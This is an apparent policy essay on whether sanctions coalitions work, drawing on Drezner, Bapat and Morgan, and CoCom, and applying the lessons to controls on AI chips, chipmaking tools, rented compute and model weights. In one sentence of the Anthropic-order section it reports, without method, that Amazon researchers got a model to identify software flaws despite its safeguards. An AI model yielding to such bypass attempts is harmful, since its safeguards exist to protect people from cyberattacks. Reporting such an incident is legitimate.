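Drezner examined whether cooperation helps sanctions succeed, using 110 cases from a data set that covers 1914 to 1990. No country cooperated with the leading country in 61 of them, and cooperation was significant in only 10. An international organization backed the sanctions in 24. Earlier studies had found that sanctions with more international support worked no better, or even worse. Drezner separated coalitions backed by an international organization from those without that backing.

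The table is calculated from Drezner's coefficients for the size of the target's concessions. Zero stands for a country acting alone without an organization's backing. The units have no natural meaning, so only the direction and relative size of the numbers matter.

| Level of cooperation | Without an organization's backing | With backing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.48 |
| Minor | −0.59 | −0.16 |
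| Modest | −1.19 | +0.16 |
| Significant | −1.78 | +0.48 |

Improvised coalitions did worse the more their members cooperated. Coalitions backed by an organization won larger concessions as cooperation increased, but they did only slightly better than a country acting alone, and only at the two higher levels of cooperation. This difference between the two kinds of coalition is the main result. The exact figures deserve little weight because some cells of the table contain so few cases.

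Drezner attributes the poor record of improvised coalitions, those without an organization's backing, to backsliding, in which governments join a coalition and later officially leave it. A target that expects this will wait for it to happen. Smuggling by private companies is the other possible explanation, but significant cooperation cost targets about 3.3 percent of national income without an organization's backing and 3.7 percent with it. If smuggling were the main problem, the gap should have been much larger.

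On this account, organizations keep members by reassuring each government that the others are staying and by giving ministers an excuse to resist their own exporters, and rarely through punishment. They can also channel money to wavering countries, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. This fits the threshold model well, because suppliers that need assurance are the kind such a forum can keep. But Drezner inferred backsliding mostly from how targets behaved and did not measure how often coalition members left.

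Bapat and Morgan (2009) later revised part of this account in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*. Using a newer and larger data set, they found that multilateral sanctions do succeed more often than unilateral ones. The size of the difference depends on the number of issues in dispute and on whether an institution is involved.

*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) checked how far such findings depend on a researcher's choice of variables. It used 842 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions from 1971 to 2000 and ran a regression for every possible combination of 18 factors that might explain success, 262,143 in all. An international institution's involvement and severe costs to the target predicted success almost regardless of which other factors were included. Having more than one country impose the sanctions made no consistent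 difference, and neither did the costs to the countries imposing them.

The last result is consistent with Martin, who linked a leader's costs to cooperation by its allies, not to concessions by the target. The study does not directly test Drezner's claim, because it did not examine the combined effect of institutions and the number of participants. But it does make the case for institutions stronger than for any other feature these studies cover.

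The institution that coordinates sanctions also matters. Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions* (2014) reports that smaller organizations are better at stopping their members from undermining sanctions, and recommends the EU over the United Nations. The EU's record on Russia since 2025 is consistent with this. Walentek found that countries were more likely to impose sanctions jointly if they had complied with earlier ones and had spent years together in the organization coordinating them. If that is also true of technology controls, a leader that breaks its own rules may find it harder to build its next coalition, even if the present one survives.

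### Lind and Mastanduno's warning about a new CoCom

Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws three discouraging lessons from CoCom for the controls on China.

Control lists grow. In the 1970s the Pentagon decided that manufacturing know-how mattered more than finished products and drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. Crises added to the pressure for longer lists, as when Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan using trucks from a plant with Western equipment. Politicians in Washington also gain by accusing each other of weakness. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the repeated expansion of the chip controls to the same forces, and expect longer lists to overload licensing officials and alienate allies.

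Controls also leak. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that the Soviets had obtained about 75 percent of their militarily significant Western technology through their intelligence services. But their economy could not spread the technology from one factory to the next, which held them back. Chinese companies are much better at spreading technology, so a leak to China may do more damage. The controls still put Chinese developers at a disadvantage. One expert estimated that a Chinese developer might need 3,000 of the weaker chips Nvidia made for China to do the work of 1,000 unrestricted ones.

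The cases also show that allies quarrel even under good conditions. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 percent of the CoCom countries' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and can retaliate by withholding minerals that their industries need.

Lind and Mastanduno therefore advise against creating a formal successor to CoCom. It would force countries to choose publicly between Washington and Beijing, and some, such as South Korea, might refuse. The United States would then be tempted to punish them. Drezner's results seem to favor building an institution. But his sample shows only how coalitions fared once an organization had agreed to back them, and governments probably agree most readily when they already want the same thing. An organization that half the suppliers declined to join would not bring the same benefits. A small,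 quiet body with modest rules, roughly what CoCom was at the start, might fit both arguments.

The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse*, an essay in a student newspaper, goes further and argues that CoCom's design hardly mattered. It credits a shared enemy, American economic power and American control of key technologies. The American share of the world economy has fallen from nearly 40 percent in 1960 to under 26 percent. These three conditions surely helped, but they do not explain why the same allies accepted stricter rules on computers and robotics while rejecting a ban on pipeline equipment in the same years.

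### Why eight cases cannot settle the question

This comparison tests nine features against eight cases, four of which involve CoCom, and the features tend to appear and disappear together. For example, when CoCom closed in 1994, its members lost their veto and their common enemy at almost the same time, so nobody can tell from that case alone which loss did more to free their exports to China.

Secrecy makes the sequence of moves uncertain. The Toshiba sale became public six years after the Soviets placed the order, and Dutch and Japanese licensing decisions on chipmaking tools are mostly secret today. Hidden leaks may also make a regime look more intact than it is.

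The United States led in all eight cases, although Britain did much of the early work on common controls and the EU has taken over much of the effort against Russia. It is therefore hard to separate the effects of leadership from the effects of the leader being American. Few other countries could threaten to cut foreign companies off from American components or had a legislature that so often wanted stricter controls than the president did.

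No data set includes regimes that never formed, and Martin noted that sanctions may never begin if every country waits for another to take the lead. Studies of existing coalitions will therefore almost always find a leader, whether or not the coalition still needs one. *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, which covers 1,325 cases from 1950 to 2022, is a much larger sample but has the same gap. It also omits proposals that allies rejected, such as the American attempt to add oil and gas equipment to CoCom's list after Poland declared martial law.

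## What this means for a coalition restricting AI compute or model weights

A coalition on AI could withhold four things from a rival: the tools that make advanced chips, the chips themselves, time on chips in someone else's data center, and the weights of finished models. In the earlier cases, relaxation spread fastest where several members could sell the same goods to the same buyer. The damage lasts longer when nobody can undo the sale. The four items differ in both respects.

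| | Chipmaking tools | Chips | Rented computing | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that matter | A few companies in three countries; only one for EUV machines | A few American designers, most of them using one Taiwanese manufacturer; Huawei in China | Any company with a large data center | Any developer with a comparable model, and anyone with a copy |
| Can the seller undo a sale? | Partly, by ending service | No | Yes, but the customer keeps any model it has trained | No |
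| How others would notice cheating | The machines are few and large, and need the maker's engineers | Trade records, inspections, rough location checks | Billing records, unless the customer hides or splits its use | Perhaps never |
| How fast it loses value | Slowly | Over several years | As soon as access ends | Often within about a year |

A coalition has its best chance with chipmaking tools. Only ASML makes EUV machines, as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* notes, so the Dutch government can withhold them without a competitor supplying them instead. Restricting most other advanced tools requires agreement among three governments, which is few enough to discuss individual sales. If a government licensed a machine and regretted it, the maker could stop supplying parts and engineers, and the output of the buyer's factory would gradually fall.

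The main suppliers of AI chips are all American. Nvidia and AMD are the best known, but Broadcom also produces Google's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an index of its research, Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 equaled about 2 million Nvidia H100s, which compute about as fast as H200s. Huawei is the main supplier outside American control, and its data center in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. The United States can therefore deny China a great deal of computing power without much allied help. For the same reason, no ally could have stopped it from licensing the H200.

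Chips are small and easy to resell, so leaks are hard to detect. Since November 2023 American exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce certain newer chip rules. A year later it had to explain that the 2023 requirement still applied, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a think tank that favors strict controls, inferred that American companies might have been selling chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad for more than a year, but could not determine how many.

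Renting computing power makes a chip's location matter less, because a Chinese developer can train a model on chips it could not import. Cloud companies already meter each customer's use and could cut it off in real time, as Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. But a customer can rent through an intermediary in a country with lax rules, or split one job among many accounts. If developers could divide a sensitive training run among ten clusters, regulators might have to set their compute threshold ten times lower. They would then have to monitor many more lawful customers and collect more data on each to tell which accounts belonged together.

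Weights are the hardest to withhold. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the developer may never notice. Their one advantage for a coalition is that they go out of date quickly. In 2025 the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the most advanced models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A coalition would therefore need to keep most models secret for only a short time, but it would have to prevent every leak during that time.

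### What 879,868 chips could do

The Commerce Department approved exactly 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for China by May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Suppose that all of them were H200s. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision often used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of that:

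879,868 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which an American rule of January 2025 would have begun to control a model's weights, would then take

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²⁰) ≈ 284,000 seconds, or a little over three days.

No one could do this, because the chips would not form one cluster. The licences divided them among competing companies, and Beijing wanted buyers to keep most of their H200s outside mainland China. Nvidia appears to have sold about 75,000 chips to all of China in its third quarter, and a company with that many in one place would need about 39 days. Most companies would also use many of their chips to run models for customers rather than to train new ones.

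The calculation is more useful for showing how long the effects of a relaxation last. Washington can stop issuing licences overnight, but a chip it has already let through keeps working until it breaks or is no longer worth the electricity it uses. In a year, the full 879,868 chips could perform about 10²⁸ operations, enough for roughly 110 runs of the threshold size, and they could do the same the next year. When the Commerce Department clarified its rules on Chinese subsidiaries in May 2026, it said that companies could keep using chips they had already bought. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to its list of alleged Chinese military companies only after Commerce had cleared their licences, by which time a refusal could stop only further sales.

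American data centers are already retiring H200s, as Tang and Tran note, but a buyer that cannot get newer chips has good reason to keep them. Even if the buyer keeps them, their share of the world's computing power will shrink. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate a fixed stock of chips would lose more than 60 percent of its share every year. The relaxation therefore matters less and less for who leads in AI, but it still affects whether China can train a model of a given size.

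### The American rule on model weights

The most detailed attempt to control weights is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last days. It required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would normally refuse the licence, except for 18 allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in those places could hold the weights without a licence if they met security conditions.

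The agency said it was this strict because anyone who obtained the weights might have the model's full abilities permanently, and anyone with an ordinary computer could pass on copies of the weights. It did not restrict customers who used a model over the internet, since they never receive the weights.

Under the rule, the United States also claimed authority over weights that foreign developers had produced with American chip technology, which extended the foreign direct product rule from hardware to the models trained on it. An Indian developer that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips, for example, would have needed Washington's permission to send the weights to another country.

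Published weights were exempt. The agency knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. Developers could also add a limited amount of training to an open model without bringing it under the rule. The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, because no one would have a reason to steal it.

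That last exemption was a test of foreign availability that adjusted automatically as open models improved. It would have spared officials from repeatedly negotiating new limits, as they had to for computers in the 1990s. But a Chinese company could also have loosened the American rule by publishing a good enough model.

The AI Diffusion Rule was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, the month most of its requirements were to take effect, that it would not enforce it. The United States wrote the rule alone, so allies had made no promises that ended with it. But the United States had promised trusted allies easier access to chips and models in return for security measures, and it withdrew that offer after only four months.

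### The order against two Anthropic models

A year later the same administration went further than the rule it had dropped. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected organizations to defend against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

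Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 26 June the government exempted some trusted organizations from the order on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The legal argument was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely was not an export.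 A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless considers the legal authority plausible. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the order ended before any court settled the question.

The episode shows that controlling access to a model is much easier than controlling its weights once they are published. Anthropic could withdraw the models within hours because users had never held a copy. If it had published the weights, the order would not have removed the copies users had already downloaded.

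The order also shows that a leading member can cut off its allies without meaning to, since it treated a Japanese bank the same way as a Russian intelligence officer. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. Since the US government did not consult its own State Department, it is unlikely to have consulted the Dutch government. An ally that loses access to a model in this way has a reason to develop or buy one that Washington cannot switch off.

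### Models from outside the coalition

Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the controls lifted. The test also covered only a few flaws, and it is weak evidence about whether other models match the more advanced abilities of Mythos 5. But the behavior that had prompted the order was already fully available abroad.

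By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the best American ones by some months. Export controls had not prevented this. According to CSIS, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia's H800, a chip that American rules did not cover until October 2023. A coalition of Western governments could stop its own developers from publishing weights, but Moonshot and DeepSeek could continue to publish theirs. Encryption was in a similar position in 1999, when foreign products were already good enough for most users. Unlike encryption software, however, a leading model takes a great many chips to train, so controls on compute can still affect how good the next open model is.

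Falling costs weaken any fixed limit. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of AI model performance had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It also cites an estimate by Cottier and colleagues of a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance.

Suppose a coalition lets a company rent a fixed amount of computing each month, enough to do some dangerous task 10 times. If the task's cost fell by a factor of 10 each year entirely because better software needed less computing, the company could do it 100 times a month after one year and 1,000 times after two, without breaking any rule. The real increase would be smaller, because part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware, which wouldn't let the company rent more computing than the limit allows.

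These figures concern running a finished model. A training threshold has a similar problem, since developers keep learning to get the same ability from fewer operations. If the amount needed fell threefold a year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 10²⁵ two years later and fall outside the rule. As chips improve, more ordinary models would also exceed 10²⁶ and come under it. The Commerce Department expected something like this and said it would consider better measures of ability as they appeared.

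### How members might share the decisions

CoCom's most distinctive feature was that members decided on exceptions together. A similar rule for AI would work best for chipmaking tools and large chip sales. The licences for the 879,868 chips allowed one group, Tencent, to buy up to 150,000, so a committee could have considered the largest buyers in a few meetings. The committee would also have given the Netherlands and Japan a say over the H200, which American companies could not offer without ASML's machines.

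Washington might not accept a veto by other members. Even if it did, the veto would restrain the leading member only if they were willing to use it, and in 1977 CoCom refused none of the American requests. Joint decisions would also be too slow for some risks. CoCom allowed 18 days to answer a request, as long as the whole Anthropic episode lasted. A coalition could let any member suspend a sale or a service immediately and then require the others' agreement to keep it suspended.

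Control lists need to change faster. Adding an item to Wassenaar's lists can take up to three years, according to CSIS. If the cost of a given AI ability fell tenfold a year, it would fall 1,000-fold in three years. The 2025 framework had a better approach, which was to schedule an annual review of how many chips each country could buy and tie the control on weights to the best open model.

The 1998 encryption limit, which lapsed after two years because any member could refuse to renew it, is a warning about how to write such a review. If the old limit instead stays in force until members agree on a new one, a single member cannot end it by refusing, but can keep it out of date. An outdated limit seems the lesser danger for chips and tools, because a sale made in the gap between two limits could not be undone.

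CSIS also examined what allied governments could do under their own laws early in the second Trump administration. Most could put a machine on a national control list without waiting for Wassenaar. The Dutch used an article of the EU's export regulation that allows this for public security, and Japan used a 1949 trade law. The allies had much less power over particular buyers and services. The EU had no equivalent of the American Entity List and had to use sanctions instead, and Japan's list covered only buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. No ally had a general power like the American one to stop its citizens from helping advanced Chinese chip factories.

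National law is therefore nearly ready to support a coalition that controls tools, but much less ready for one that controls rented computing, where restrictions depend on who the buyer is. New laws would also make allied controls harder to drop when Washington relaxes its own. A Dutch licence requirement stays in force until the Dutch government changes it, whereas an ally that only complies with an American extraterritorial rule can sell as soon as that rule ends.

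Park, who wants Washington to offset its allies' losses, credits the 2025 framework with giving trusted allies wider access to American technology. Such access costs American taxpayers nothing, but cash compensation would be harder to fund. The American charge of 25 percent on the $2.4 billion of chips that Nvidia sold China in one quarter would raise about $600 million, while the MATCH Act might cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales. ASML would lose less in profits than in sales, but the gap would still be large. A coalition that funded its restrictions by selling chips to China would also have an incentive to sell more of the chips it was trying to restrict.

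### Checking compliance and planning for the leader's exit

Members need some assurance that the others are still restricting exports, and the Wassenaar Arrangement provides very little. A coalition could do better if its members shared their licensing decisions for tools and chips, both approvals and refusals, before any delivery.

Checking what happens after delivery is harder. Sellers of the H200 must identify the buyer's remote users and prevent unauthorized resale, but Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit this inside China. Nvidia has developed software that can report which country a chip is in but cannot disable the chip, and it apparently works only on Blackwell-class chips. Early versions of such location checks were accurate only to within a few hundred miles, so they might not distinguish a data center in Singapore from one in Malaysia. Inspectors who cannot visit every site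 could still use them to identify chips that had stopped reporting or turned up in an unexpected region.

Inspections don't help if the leading member openly relaxes its own controls. The Senate's MATCH Act would restore American controls within 60 days if an ally weakened its matching rules. A fairer coalition would also have a rule for when the United States weakens its own. If it wanted to sell something that its allies were also withholding, at the expense of their own sales, it might have to give notice, explain its reasons and release them from the corresponding promise.

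During a notice period, the allies' companies would want to start selling before the leader did, so the coalition would have to freeze new licences for every member, including the departing leader. Releasing allies from their promise could also start the cascade the coalition fears. But the threat of that cascade might make Washington hesitate, and allies would probably be more willing to join if they knew they would not be the last to sell.

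Any member that wants to relax its controls could also do so in the way that is easiest to reverse. Renting a Chinese company time on H200s in Norway gives it computing power until the contract ends, while selling it the chips gives it that power for years. Some members of Tang and Tran's working group thought it feasible to attach conditions to chips exported to foreign data centers, such as approved locations and screened users. A renter would still keep any model it had trained, so renting is unsuitable for the most dangerous work.

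### Denying a rival or limiting everyone

A denial regime keeps a technology from a rival that has not agreed to go without it, while a mutual limit binds all the members, including the rival. For example, the United States and China might both promise not to train models above a certain size. The rival would then have its own reason to comply, as long as it believed the other side was complying.

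If the United States relaxes a denial regime, China gets more chips. If it instead broke a mutual limit on AI training, it would train a larger model itself, and China would immediately lose its reason for restraint. The decision to keep or break that limit would depend less on allies than on the two countries with the most computing power, but allies' cooperation would still matter for making sure that neither side was training its models elsewhere.

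Denial and mutual limits also need different kinds of verification. Suppliers can enforce a denial partly by watching their own exports, but a mutual limit requires each side to let the other check what it is doing at home. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule combined the two by offering countries reactors if inspectors could visit all their nuclear sites. A chip coalition might similarly offer China chips in return for inspections. Beijing might refuse, since Tang and Tran suggest that closer monitoring increases its fear of espionage and gives it another reason to rely on its own chips.

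A long denial could make a mutual limit harder to reach later if it leads China to rely on its own chips, because foreign governments can estimate Nvidia's chip sales to China more easily than Huawei's production there. But a looser policy would probably not have kept China dependent on foreign chips, since Beijing was limiting imports to protect its chipmakers even when Washington was willing to sell. Denial might also make China more willing to negotiate by giving it something to gain from a deal. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

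### The case against a coalition

Some critics think a coalition would mainly help Chinese companies. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limiting the release and export of American models could drive foreign customers to Chinese rivals. This backfill objection is strong for ordinary models, because a customer in Brazil can download a good Chinese one for free. It is weaker for chips, because Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 policy could let China buy just under a million chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would make in 2026.

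A second objection is that the delay would be too short to justify an elaborate international system, which might gain only a few months if open models catch up within a year. A few months can still be valuable when there is a specific task to finish. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to defenders first so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. It is much harder to say what a few months would be worth as a general lead in AI, with no such task.

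Controls also deny technology to people who pose no threat. The Commerce Department itself argued in 2025 that foreign companies and researchers would find uses for advanced AI that American ones would miss. Closer monitoring of rented computing would mainly affect lawful users, including universities and start-ups, while a state-backed customer would have more ways to hide. Tang and Tran's working group thought a carefully set threshold could spare most lawful users, since ordinary projects use far less computing than the largest training runs. But falling costs would put pressure on regulators to lower the threshold.

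Giving one government so much control is also dangerous. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for advanced models in August 2026, after the Anthropic order, and declined to publish it. Allies cannot match the framework's rules unless they can read them. They might also reasonably fear that Washington would use its control over chips and models to win other disputes, as it has used export controls in trade talks with China.

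The United States has not settled what it wants its controls to achieve. Tang and Tran ask whether the aim is to cap China's abilities, to slow its progress, or only to influence the conditions under which it develops. Selling the H200 would defeat the first aim, might be compatible with the second, and could serve the third. Until members agree on the aim, they cannot tell whether a particular sale is a breach or a sensible adjustment, or when the controls should end.
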